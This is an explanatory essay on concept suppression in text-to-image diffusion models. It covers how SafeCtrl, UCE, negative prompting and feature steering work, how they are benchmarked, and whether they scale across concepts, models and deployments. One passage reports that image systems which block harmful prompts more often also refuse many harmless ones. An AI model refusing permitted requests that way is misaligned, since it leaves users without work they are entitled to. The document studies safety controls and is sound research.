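# Whether suppression-based content control can scale in generative models

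## What the claim says and what would test it

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the web, so the models learn to draw not only ordinary subjects but also nudity, gore, named people, protected characters and the styles of living artists. Content control is any attempt to keep content like this out of the pictures users get.

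In August 2025, researchers at Fudan University and Purple Mountain Laboratories published SafeCtrl, an add-on that finds and weakens the unwanted part of an image while the image is still forming. The abstract of *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) concludes that "decoupled, suppression-based control is a highly effective and scalable direction" for making generative models more responsible. The researchers offer this as an interpretation of their results, not as proof.

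The experiments behind that sentence cover less than it claims. "Highly effective" rests on counts of nudity in images from one model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. For ghosts, monsters, knives and guns, the paper offers sample pictures but no numbers. Zhang and colleagues explain "scalable" in terms of labelling work. Part of their control learns from whole images labelled safe or unsafe, so nobody has to outline the unsafe region by hand for that part. The part that locates unsafe regions still needs outlined examples, about ten images per concept. "Direction" makes this a claim about a line of research, so results for SafeCtrl alone would neither refute nor establish it.

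*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, is also optimistic. It calls concept erasure, the usual name for this work, "a scalable and modular approach" to safety. A concept here is whatever a developer wants to block, such as a named person, an artist's style, a character, or a whole category like nudity.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

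Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that most of this research uses, is a diffusion model. During training, a program takes a real image and adds a little random noise to it, over and over, until only noise is left. One step looks like this:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big)$$

The image at step $t$ is the previous image, slightly faded, plus random noise of variance $\beta_t$. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in such an image. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the network's estimate, and repeats, typically about 50 times. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and decompresses it at the end. The layout forms before the detail, so a control that strongly alters the first steps can change the whole composition.

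The words come in through a text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embeddings. At every denoising step, cross-attention layers let each patch of the image draw on those vectors:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$ comes from the image patches, $K$ and $V$ come from the words, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the query vectors. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each patch fits each word. The softmax turns each patch's scores into shares that add up to one, and the patch receives a blend of $V$ weighted by those shares. With the prompt "Pikachu holding a banana on a beach", the patches forming the figure take most from "Pikachu" and the background takes most from "beach". A control can interfere with the embeddings, the attention or the noise estimate, or it can work outside the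 model and inspect its inputs and outputs.

The model stores what Pikachu looks like in its weights, the numbers set during training, but not in any single place among them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from the point that nobody can look up one item in a trained model and delete it the way one can delete a database entry.

### One prompt, four treatments

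Suppose a company wants no pictures of Pikachu, and a user types "Pikachu holding a banana on a beach".

A filter is a separate check that refuses the prompt if it contains the character's name, or withholds the finished image if the character appears in it. The user gets an error message or a black square, so they don't get the beach they asked for either.

Replacement swaps in something the designer chose beforehand. If that is a rabbit, the user gets a rabbit with a banana. Zhang and colleagues, who built a system of this kind before SafeCtrl, object that a fixed substitute can clash with the scene. Their examples include a figure in pyjamas in a garden.

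Suppression in SafeCtrl weakens the influence of "Pikachu" without specifying a substitute, so the model fills the gap with whatever fits the rest of the prompt. The model retains what it learned about Pikachu's appearance, and some controls depend on this kind of knowledge. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) describe one that steers each denoising step away from a written list of unwanted content. They point out that the steering would fail if the model had never learned what the list refers to, so they advise against removing all such material from the training data.

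Removal means the model lacks the knowledge. The cleanest way to achieve this is to train a new model without any pictures of Pikachu. This is expensive, and it guarantees only that the pictures are absent from the data, not that the model can't draw Pikachu. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on Creative Commons images. It can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because the data included people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World. A model trained without official Pikachu art might likewise learn to draw something close to Pikachu from photographs of costumes.

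The lines between these are less clear than the example suggests. Bogen and colleagues count filters as a form of suppression, since a filter also leaves the model's knowledge intact, and they add that a filter has to learn what Spider-Man looks like to block him. A system can therefore hold the knowledge even when its image model does not. Many methods that edit the model's weights are called "erasure" or "unlearning", but whether each one removes anything is an open question. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that steer a model around a concept from methods that make the model less able to produce it at all. In the paper's tests, several well-known edits left recoverable traces of the concept, and the more thorough ones tended to do more harm to unrelated concepts. An edit called "erasure" still counts as suppression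 if there is no assurance that the model has lost the knowledge.

### What decoupling promises

Suppression and decoupling are different properties. A decoupled control is a separate component that leaves the generating model's weights unchanged, so a weight edit can suppress a concept without being decoupled.

The main promise is that the model stays intact. Zhang and colleagues blame the usual trade-off between safety and image quality on "tight coupling" between the two, so they freeze the model and act only on the regions that look unsafe. Freezing the weights does not guarantee unchanged images, however, because a control that acts on the wrong region spoils a harmless image just as an edited model would.

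Decoupling should also make the block list easy to update. In Schramowski and colleagues' method, the list is a line of twenty terms, from "hate" to "cruelty", and whoever runs the model can add or delete one. Updating SafeCtrl requires somewhat more, since its detector needs those ten or so outlined images.

There is also early support for reusing controls on other models. In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), two controls that take only a written instruction strongly reduced inappropriate output on every image model tested. SafeCtrl's trained layers, however, read the internal features of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so they would presumably need retraining for another model. The method would still carry over, which is useful, but less so than a component that works on other models unchanged.

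### Three lines of scaling

The word "scalable" could refer to growth in at least three different things, and success with one implies little about success with the others.

One is the number and kind of concepts on the list. A company that takes requests from artists, actors and studios could end up with thousands of entries. The kind of concept matters as much. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods on 33 target concepts: celebrities, artist styles, characters and other intellectual property, and content that is not safe for work (NSFW). One of the methods, UCE, is a closed-form edit, which changes weights by solving an equation instead of training further. It cut the share of images with the target celebrity from 62.8% to 0.1%, but the share with NSFW content fell only from 64.7% to 60.3%. Moon and colleagues suspect that the wide range of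 words for NSFW content explains the weaker result.

To scale, suppression would also have to work across a range of models. Most published numbers come from Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 to 2.1. Newer generators often have a different internal layout, and *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) describes a method that had to be designed specifically for flow matching, a related way of turning noise into images. Users also retrain models for their own purposes after release.

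The last is the range of deployment settings. On a company's own service, the company runs the model and every control around it. On a hosting platform, the platform runs models that others made or altered. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The difference was already visible in 2022, when Schramowski and colleagues tried a public image site, lexica.art, with examples that Stable Diffusion's safety checker would have withheld. The site produced the images, apparently without restriction.

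### What the usual numbers measure

Most papers test on I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". Schramowski and colleagues built it from 26 keywords for seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched lexica.art's gallery for each keyword, took the prompts behind the top results and removed duplicates, leaving 4,703 prompts. Real users wrote these prompts, and only 1.5% have toxic wording, so I2P mostly tests whether a model produces such content when nobody plainly asked for it. On I2P, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time.

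I2P is a rather weak test of nudity suppression, though most papers use it for that. The search did not guarantee that a prompt would produce a bad image, and Moon and colleagues note that only 2.8% of the images score above 50% on the standard nudity detector. When they wrote more direct prompts, the share of NSFW images from the unprotected model rose from 33.9% to 64.7%. A control can perform well on one set of prompts but poorly on the other, so *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) uses both I2P and prompts that name the target outright.

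The detector is NudeNet, a small program that looks for exposed body parts, and its counts are not comparable across papers. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) counts body parts above a confidence threshold of 0.6 and reports 646 for plain Stable Diffusion 1.4, against 15 to 23 for recent methods. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.45. *ActErase* (2026) counts both body parts and the images that contain them. Zhang and colleagues describe their own figures (586 without a control, 55 with SafeCtrl) as detections in one place and as unsafe images in another. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) also warns of bias and false positives in NudeNet, and adds a larger model as a second judge.

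A nudity count also covers only part of I2P. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) applied Q16, a detector for inappropriate content in general, to images generated from the same prompts. Q16 flagged 30.8% of images from unmodified Stable Diffusion, between 26.3% and 27.9% from three controlled versions, and 35.9% from a fourth. Some of these flags may be detector errors. Schramowski and colleagues found that Q16 flags some harmless images, and they estimated a false positive rate of roughly 9% for their combined Q16 and NudeNet check. Their strongest setting reduced flagged images to that same level, below which the check can hardly detect improvement.

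Two further numbers are supposed to show that nothing else has suffered. FID compares a batch of generated images with a batch of reference images, usually for 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\sqrt{\Sigma_r\Sigma_g}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network extracts from the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. A lower FID is better. FID summarizes a very broad set of scenes in one number, so it can miss the loss of particular things. When Moon and colleagues used MACE, another weight-editing method, to block celebrities, FID improved slightly, from 13.20 to 12.98, but the model's success at drawing concepts close to the blocked ones fell from 48% to 24%. FID can also overstate the harm to image quality. With the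 strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' method, FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, yet users judged the resulting images as good as the originals or better 63.6% of the time.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. The CLIP model maps the image and the prompt to vectors in a shared space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. A higher score is better for retained concepts, which the model should still draw as before. For prompts that contain the target, the score is ambiguous. A beach scene without Pikachu should match "Pikachu holding a banana on a beach" less well, so a high score may only mean that the control did nothing.

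Collateral damage, the harm to retained concepts, tends to affect concepts close to the target, which none of these averages measure. After Moon and colleagues blocked Pikachu, they asked each model for "a photo of banana". The original model produced a banana in eight of ten images, while the seven controlled versions did so in between one and six. Ten images is a small sample, but the drop appears with every method, and Pikachu and bananas share little except a colour.

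### Results that would count for or against

Bogen and colleagues argue that suppression is inherently imperfect and that policymakers should ask for reasonable best efforts rather than perfection. A fair test would therefore measure how well suppression performs as the load grows and compare it with alternatives under the same load.

The test for concepts is to lengthen the list of blocked concepts from one to hundreds, include different kinds, and measure the effects on both the targets and closely related concepts. The claim gains support if the targets stay rare in the output, damage to related concepts levels off, and each new entry takes about as much work to add as the last. It loses support if the damage keeps growing with every entry, or if a new entry weakens the block on an old one. A control that works on ten thousand names but not on nudity would support a narrower claim about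 names.

The strongest evidence that suppression scales across models would be a single control that works unaltered on generators with different internals. A method that needs modest retraining for each model would be weaker evidence. If every new generation of models needs a new method, or if ordinary retraining by users brings the suppressed concept back, the control has not scaled across models.

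The claim looks weakest in deployment. A decoupled control leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who has the weights without the control has the original model, and no experiment is needed to show this. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about open-weight models, noting that system-level guardrails don't come with the weights, so each developer who builds on a model has to add them again. The claim would hold in deployment if controls stayed in place on hosting platforms and in downloaded copies, either because the people running them keep the controls on or because the controls are hard to remove. If controls stay in place only on services that one company runs entirely, they can scale only as far as that company's services do.

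"Responsible" requires more than a low count of bad images, including few wrongful blocks. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial and open image models on 1,800 harmless prompts that merely sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones. The systems that handled the harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Refusals also depended heavily on the surrounding system. DALL-E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts about private individuals through its API and 88% through the ChatGPT-based web version. These systems mostly refuse prompts or withhold images, so the figures do not carry over directly to suppression inside the image. A wrongful block there would slightly change the picture, which is harder for users to notice and for researchers to count.

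Someone also has to be accountable for the list of suppressed terms. The twenty terms of Schramowski and colleagues include "suffering", "blood" and "weapons", which would cover a good deal of religious art and most paintings of battles. They offer four strengths of control because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different ones. They also warn that others could use the same technique for censorship, and say that anyone who deploys it should state openly what it suppresses. Cheng and colleagues likewise find no universal definition of a harmful prompt. A responsible deployment would at least need a published list, a named body that decides what goes on it, and a way for users to contest a block. Decoupling makes the list easier to publish and correct than a change to the model's weights, but it also makes it easier to add terms without disclosing it.

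## How suppression works inside and around a model

A developer can block a concept in a diffusion model at several points between the prompt and the finished picture, and the choice of point largely determines what it takes to block another. Some controls make every image slower to generate but let the developer add a concept by typing a word. Others add no time per image but alter the model, or need labelled pictures for each blocked concept. Most of these controls act on the U-Net, the network that estimates the noise in Stable Diffusion, or on the text embeddings that feed it.

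### Guidance during generation

Image generators already use a kind of steering for ordinary prompts. At each denoising step, the U-Net estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference. Researchers call this classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\emptyset}+s\,(\epsilon_{p}-\epsilon_{\emptyset})$$

Here $\epsilon_{p}$ is the estimate with the prompt, $\epsilon_{\emptyset}$ is the estimate with the empty prompt, and $s$ is the guidance scale, 7.5 by default. With $s=1$ the empty-prompt estimate cancels out. Larger values push the picture harder towards the prompt.

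Negative prompting puts a description of the unwanted content where the empty prompt was:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{np}+s\,(\epsilon_{p}-\epsilon_{np})$$

If the negative prompt is "Pikachu", each step moves away from what the U-Net would draw for "Pikachu" and towards what it would draw for the user's prompt. This adds nothing to the model, needs no training, and takes no longer than ordinary guidance, since the U-Net still makes two estimates per step. Schramowski and colleagues apply their list of twenty terms through a modified form of this rule.

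Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, show when the rule breaks down. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the two estimates, $\lVert\epsilon_{p}-\epsilon_{np}\rVert$. Subtracting $\epsilon_{np}$ from both sides of the rule gives

$$\lVert\hat{\epsilon}-\epsilon_{np}\rVert=s\,\delta$$

so the push away from the unwanted concept shrinks in proportion to $\delta$. Suppose a user types only "Pikachu" and the negative prompt is also "Pikachu". The two estimates are identical, $\delta$ is zero, and the rule returns $\epsilon_{np}$, which is the estimate for drawing Pikachu.

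The effect is visible with harmless objects. Jain and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for ten kinds of object, with prompts like "Image of a golf ball", and used the same object as the negative prompt. An image classifier still recognized a golf ball in 45.6% of the golf ball pictures. The average across all ten objects was 19.4%, down from 78.2% with no control applied. Raising $s$ doesn't fix this, because it multiplies a quantity that is going to zero. When they raised it from 7.5 to 20, both suppression and image quality got worse, with FID rising from 18.33 to 25.33.

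Their own method, TraSCE, changes the starting point of the rule back to the empty prompt:

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\emptyset}+s\,(\epsilon_{p}-\epsilon_{np})$$

When the two estimates coincide, the program now falls back on the empty prompt and draws something arbitrary instead of the target. TraSCE also nudges the unfinished image at each step to reduce $\delta$, the distance between the estimates, which makes the fallback more likely. The nudge is scaled by $\exp(-\delta^{2}/2\sigma^{2})$. With $\sigma=1$, this factor is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.01 at a distance of 3, so the nudge mostly affects prompts that already resemble the target. The distance does not perfectly separate harmless prompts from these, since it was below 1 for harmless prompts about 10% of the time. On every set of prompts written to get round suppression, TraSCE let through less nudity than plain negative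 prompting.

TraSCE does considerable harm to concepts other than its target. In the test with ten objects, it reduced recognition of the target to 0.06%, but recognition of the nine other objects fell from 78.2% to 55.8%. Plain negative prompting did almost as much damage (56.9%). UCE, the closed-form edit from the previous section, left 2.6% of the targets recognizable and did not harm the others (79.8%). The classifier has its own biases (it tends to see parachutes in aerial scenes), but that hardly explains a gap this large. Jain and colleagues point out that TraSCE has no list of concepts to preserve. Another reason may be that $\epsilon_{np}$ enters the calculation for every prompt, whether or not the target is likely to appear. FID on everyday scenes barely reflected the loss, rising from 16.71 to 17.41 when the target was nudity.

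The method also noticeably slows image generation. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, plain negative prompting took 5.45 seconds per image. Starting from the empty prompt raised the time to 6.80 seconds because it requires a third noise estimate per step. The full method, which also computes a gradient at every step for the nudge, took 14.29 seconds.

Adding a concept means typing another word into the negative prompt, so the time per image stays the same. Jain and colleagues show this for pairs such as "Van Gogh, starry night", though only in sample images. Long lists are harder to handle because Stable Diffusion's text encoder takes in at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and a single noise estimate has to represent the whole list. Giving each concept its own estimate would avoid this, but a thousand concepts would need a thousand extra U-Net runs at every step.

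### Closed-form edits of cross-attention

Every cross-attention layer has two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which map a word's embedding to the key and value that the image patches use. If a developer changes these matrices so that "Pikachu" produces the key and value of another word, the rest of the U-Net receives no information that the prompt contained "Pikachu".

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced UCE, which makes this change for many concepts in one calculation. The developer supplies a set $E$ of target concepts, a destination $c_i^*$ for each target $c_i$, and a set $P$ of concepts to retain. In the general form that Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, give for edits of this family, the new matrix $W$ minimizes

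$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-W_{old}\,c_i^*\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{old}\,c_j\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W_{old}\rVert_F^2$$

The target term is small when each blocked word produces the output of its destination. The retention term is small when the words in $P$ produce the same output as before. The stability term keeps the whole matrix close to the old one, and the two weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last two terms count. Because every term is a square, setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

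$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W_{old}\,c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_{P}W_{old}\,c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda_2W_{old}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\lambda_1\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}+\lambda_2I\Big)^{-1}$$

When there are fewer concepts than embedding dimensions, the sums alone form a matrix with no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that the stability term also guarantees that the inverse exists.

A case with one target and no retained concepts shows where collateral damage comes from. Let the target $c$ and some other word $e$ both have length one, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them, a measure of how similar they are. The formula then reduces to

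$$We-W_{old}\,e=\frac{\rho}{1+\lambda_2}\,\big(W_{old}\,c^*-W_{old}\,c\big)$$

The edit shifts every other word in the same direction as the target, in proportion to its similarity to the target. If $\lambda_2$ is 0.2, the target moves 83% of the full distance to its destination, and a word with a similarity of 0.6 moves by 50% of that full distance. An unrelated word with $\rho=0$ does not move.

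Gandikota and colleagues added the retention term for this reason. TIME, an earlier method, had only the target and stability terms, and they warn that an edit to make doctors female might also change teachers. The retention term can keep teachers unchanged, but only if someone thinks to list them.

Gandikota and colleagues choose what to map a concept to based on the kind of concept. They map an artist's name to "art" to suppress the artist's style, and they map nudity to the empty prompt. The calculation takes less than a minute and does not slow generation afterwards.

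UCE suppresses content by changing the model's own weights, so the suppression isn't decoupled from the model, and anyone who wants the old behaviour back needs a copy of the old weights. Unlike a separate component, the edit comes with the model when someone downloads it. Gandikota and colleagues present such edits as a way to remove knowledge from the weights, and contrast them with filters that users of open models can easily switch off. But UCE changes only how the model translates words into keys and values. It leaves the layers that turn those into shapes and textures unchanged, so the edit alone doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer draw the target.

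Computation hardly limits how many concepts a developer can suppress. Each new concept adds one term to each sum, and the matrix to invert stays the same size. Deng and colleagues report suppressing 50 concepts in 120 seconds with a more elaborate edit of the same family. The developer needs a name and a destination for each target, but no images. However, image quality can suffer as edits accumulate. In Gandikota and colleagues' work, it collapsed somewhere between 100 and 500 suppressed artists.

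Two refinements are meant to make the edits more precise. LocoEdit, as described in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), changes only the layers and attention heads most responsible for the target concept. The second refinement changes how the edits represent that concept. Existing methods use the text encoder's response to a few short prompts that name the target. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* argues that these do not reliably cover other ways of asking for it, and proposes using activations inside the cross-attention layers instead.

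### Steering internal features

While a network processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations or features. A control can change these on the way through, without touching the weights. The simplest version treats a concept as a direction in the space of features and subtracts whatever lies along it:

$$h'=h-(u^{\top}h)\,u$$

Here $h$ is the feature vector and $u$ is a unit vector in the concept's direction. The subtraction is larger when $h$ contains more of the concept, and it leaves $h$ unchanged when $h$ is orthogonal to $u$. For several concepts, the control uses a matrix $U$ whose orthonormal columns span the concept directions, and computes $h'=(I-UU^{\top})h$.

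Methods differ in where they apply this idea. SAFREE, which Jain and colleagues used for comparison, finds the subspace of text embeddings that belongs to a concept and filters the prompt against it before denoising starts. It also weakens certain features later. Image generation with SAFREE took 6.90 seconds on the same A100, about as long as with TraSCE without the nudge. Another method Jain and colleagues describe finds directions inside the U-Net and steers each denoising step away from them.

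*ActErase* replaces features instead of subtracting a direction. Its premise is that most activations carry generic content and only a small part represents the target. To find that part, the method runs pairs of prompts through the model and finds where the activations differ. During generation, it replaces those activations with others as they occur. It requires no training, but each new concept needs its own comparison of prompts.

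Suppression could also act on the text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* builds on studies that traced information about visual attributes to the encoder's early self-attention layers. If those findings are right, a control could change a small part of the encoder and leave the U-Net unchanged.

All of this assumes, as Xie and colleagues state, that concepts are at least partly disentangled, so that each has features of its own. The assumption holds better for some concepts than for others. Few-shot Unlearning, which Xie and colleagues describe, retrains part of the text encoder on four real images per concept. It works for concepts with a clear location in the encoder but less well for "church" and "freedom". A church shares walls, windows and towers with many other buildings, so there may be no direction that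 represents only churches.

Feature steering is decoupled as long as it runs alongside the model. However, a developer can turn a fixed projection into a weight edit at any time, because projecting the output of a linear layer gives exactly the same result as replacing its matrix $W$ with $(I-UU^{\top})W$. A change that depends on the prompt cannot be converted this way.

Each suppressed concept adds one or a few directions to the projection, which take up little memory and almost no computing time. But each independent direction removes a dimension from the feature space. If there were as many independent directions as dimensions, the projection would delete everything, and it would presumably start damaging retained concepts well before that.

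### Detachable modules

A module is a trained component that a developer can attach to the model and later remove. The usual kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. SPM trains adapters for separate concepts and combines them as needed. MACE also trains one LoRA per concept but then merges them into the weights through a closed-form calculation, so the final result is an edit rather than a set of modules.

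Training one adapter per concept takes more computation as the number of concepts grows. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* says MACE requires a lot of computation for this reason, although it can handle up to 100 concepts at once. Deng and colleagues make the same criticism of extra data and additional modules in general.

Some modules check for an unwanted concept before suppressing anything. *Concept Replacer* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the whole U-Net as a detector that marks the region where the concept is forming. Inside that region, cross-attention uses a prompt for the chosen substitute, while the rest of the picture follows the user's prompt. *Concept Corrector* (2025) needs no training. It checks intermediate images during generation and changes the attention only after finding the concept. It appeared six months before SafeCtrl, so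 the SafeCtrl paper's claim to have pioneered "detect-then-suppress" is too strong, although SafeCtrl's trained components are new.

Checking for unwanted content before intervening has a clear advantage over guidance: in principle, it leaves images without that content unchanged, whereas a negative prompt affects every image. However, its effectiveness is limited by the detector, which has to recognize the concept in a half-finished picture.

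### SafeCtrl step by step

In one example from the SafeCtrl paper, Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws an explicit picture for the prompt "An artist rinsing off sweat in a snowy mountain hot spring". A tool that rewrites prompts avoids this by having the artist take photographs fully clothed, which loses the scene. SafeCtrl is designed to keep the artist, the spring and the mist, and change only the body.

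Its detector contains a small set of trainable vectors, the unsafe tokens. They play the part of words that no user types. In training, one might come to stand for nudity and another for violence. At each denoising step, one trained matrix turns the U-Net's image features into queries and another turns the unsafe tokens into keys. Comparing them gives a map, $A_{cross}$, of how strongly each patch of the image matches the tokens. A second map, $A_{self}$, records how strongly the patches relate to each other. The product of the two is the risk map:

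$$M=\mathrm{vec}(A_{cross})\cdot A_{self}$$

A patch therefore scores high if the patches most closely related to it match an unsafe token, even if its own match is weak. This helps fill in a shoulder or a leg that the first map only partly marked.

To train the detector, Zhang and colleagues supply images in which someone has outlined the region concerned. Training adjusts the tokens and the two matrices so that both maps agree with the outline $M'$:

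$$\mathcal{L}_{detect}=\lambda_{ce}\,\mathrm{CE}(A_{cross},M')+\lambda_{mse}\,\lVert M-M'\rVert^2$$

The cross-entropy term, CE, trains the tokens to detect the intended content, and the squared error sharpens the final map. During generation, the control keeps the region from flickering between steps by computing a smoothed map, $\bar{M}$, which gives a weight of 0.7 to the new map and 0.3 to the running average from earlier steps.

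Suppression takes place on a parallel attention path. The U-Net computes its usual attention output $Z$ from the prompt. Beside it, SafeCtrl applies two matrices of its own, $W'_K$ and $W'_V$, to the same text embeddings $c$, and uses the same queries $Q$:

$$Z'=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V',\qquad K'=W'_Kc,\quad V'=W'_Vc$$

These are the same two translations, from words to keys and from words to values, that UCE edits. UCE overwrites them for the whole image, while SafeCtrl keeps the originals and trains a second pair. The risk map then decides how much of each output a patch receives:

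$$Z_{new}=Z\odot(1-\bar{M})+Z'\odot\bar{M}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means patch-by-patch multiplication. Where $\bar{M}$ is 0.9, the patch gets 90% of the safe output and 10% of the unmodified model's output. Where $\bar{M}$ is zero, the patch gets only the unmodified model's output.

The paper claims that this leaves safe areas "entirely untouched". That is true within a single attention layer where the map is exactly zero, but later layers of the U-Net mix information between patches, so a change to the body can still alter the water around it.

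Zhang and colleagues train the two new matrices on pairs of whole images, one safe and preferred, the other unsafe and rejected. They use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which developers also use to fit language models to human preferences. Training adds noise to both images and compares how well the model with SafeCtrl attached and a frozen reference model estimate that noise. The loss falls when the model with SafeCtrl becomes better than the reference at denoising the preferred image and worse at denoising the rejected one. The U-Net's own weights stay fixed, so training changes only the matrices in the new path.

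Preference training does not use the risk map, so it needs no outlines. The matrices are trained to make a whole image safe, and the map confines their effect to one region only when a user generates a picture. They are therefore never trained on the task they perform in use, which is to fill one region so that it fits an otherwise unmodified image. The only way to tell whether this matters is to examine the finished images.

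SafeCtrl acts mainly in the late steps of generation. Zhang and colleagues measured its detector's accuracy across the whole process, from step 1,000 (pure noise) down to step 1. Accuracy starts low, rises sharply, and levels off below about step 200, which would be the last ten steps in a run of 50 evenly spaced ones. By then the composition is in place, which helps the result resemble the original picture. This may also explain the sample pictures, in which a ghost becomes a snowman, a monster becomes a cat and a gun becomes a toy, each with the outline of the original. Concept Replacer intervenes in the early steps, when the model can still form a different object. Late suppression seems well suited to bare skin, but less so to a concept that depends on the composition, such as one person attacking another.

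### What the SafeCtrl experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeCtrl only on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with nudity as the target. The table gives their results for SafeCtrl with and without its region mask, and for three of the methods they compared it with. The CLIP scores are multiplied by 100.

| Control | Nudity detections on I2P | FID on I2P | CLIP on I2P | FID on COCO | CLIP on COCO |
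|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 586 | – | 31.65 | 14.87 | 31.53 |
| SafeCtrl | 55 | 12.14 | 31.54 | 15.18 | 31.30 |
| SafeCtrl without mask | 48 | 20.69 | 30.53 | – | – |
| Concept Replacer | 126 | 17.88 | 30.68 | 15.15 | 30.67 |
| MACE | 111 | 33.43 | 23.64 | 13.42 | 29.41 |
| UCE | 182 | 14.82 | 31.32 | 16.09 | 31.29 |

SafeCtrl cut detections by about 91%, and the match between image and prompt hardly changed. The table has no FID on I2P for the unmodified model, presumably because its own images serve as the reference. If so, FID here measures how far each control shifted the images from the unmodified model's. A control that works has to change some images, so a score of zero would be a bad result.

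The comparison with and without the mask is the most informative part of the paper because only the mask changes. Without it, the safe path applies to the whole image. Detections then fall slightly further, from 55 to 48, but FID worsens from 12.14 to 20.69. Restricting suppression to a region therefore allows seven more detections but avoids much of the change to the images, which supports acting locally. The comparison is weaker evidence about decoupling, since both versions leave the U-Net's weights alone and the version without the mask still changed the images more than UCE did.

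The comparison with other methods is less reliable. Concept Replacer's two COCO figures are identical to those in Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper, which measured its reductions in nudity against Stable Diffusion 1.4, so some rows may describe methods running on a different model from SafeCtrl's. AC, a competitor omitted from the table above, has 838 detections, more than the model with no control. On COCO, Concept Replacer is marginally closer than SafeCtrl to the original model in FID, and AC is closer in CLIP score, although the paper claims that SafeCtrl's scores are the closest.

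Zhang and colleagues had no large collection of unsafe images with outlines, so they tested SafeCtrl's detector on cars, horses and faces. They scored it by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover together. SafeCtrl reached 72.1% on cars, 78.3% on faces and 65.7% on horses, between 0.2 and 2.8 points above Concept Replacer. It also has the advantage of not needing the second U-Net that the older detector uses. But a horse has a fairly definite outline, and these scores are weak evidence of how well the detector finds violence, or how often it marks something harmless, such as a swimmer or a classical statue.

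The only counts are for nudity. There are none for artists' styles, named people or characters, which would make up most of a long list of concepts. A style could be particularly difficult for a control that depends on regions, because it covers the whole picture. The mask would then cover everything, and the version without a mask gives some idea of the effect on image quality.

The paper calls SafeCtrl lightweight, and it clearly is compared with a copied U-Net, but the main results don't include running times or parameter counts. They also don't include a test that suppresses several concepts at once and measures each one separately.

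The design allows a rough estimate of how much more computation and preparation a longer list of concepts would need. The time per image should grow slowly, because the parallel path runs once per attention layer however many concepts there are, and a few more unsafe tokens add little computation. Preparation grows in proportion to the list. At ten outlined images per concept, a thousand concepts would need ten thousand outlines, plus preference pairs that cover them all, while UCE would need a thousand names.

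Every concept would also share the same two matrices, $W'_K$ and $W'_V$. The risk map marks where unwanted content appears but, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, not which concept was detected. The matrices therefore have to produce a suitable alternative from the prompt and image features alone, whether the unwanted content is a naked body, a gun or Pikachu. Adding a concept means retraining the matrices, which could change how they treat existing concepts.

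## What theory predicts when many concepts are suppressed at once

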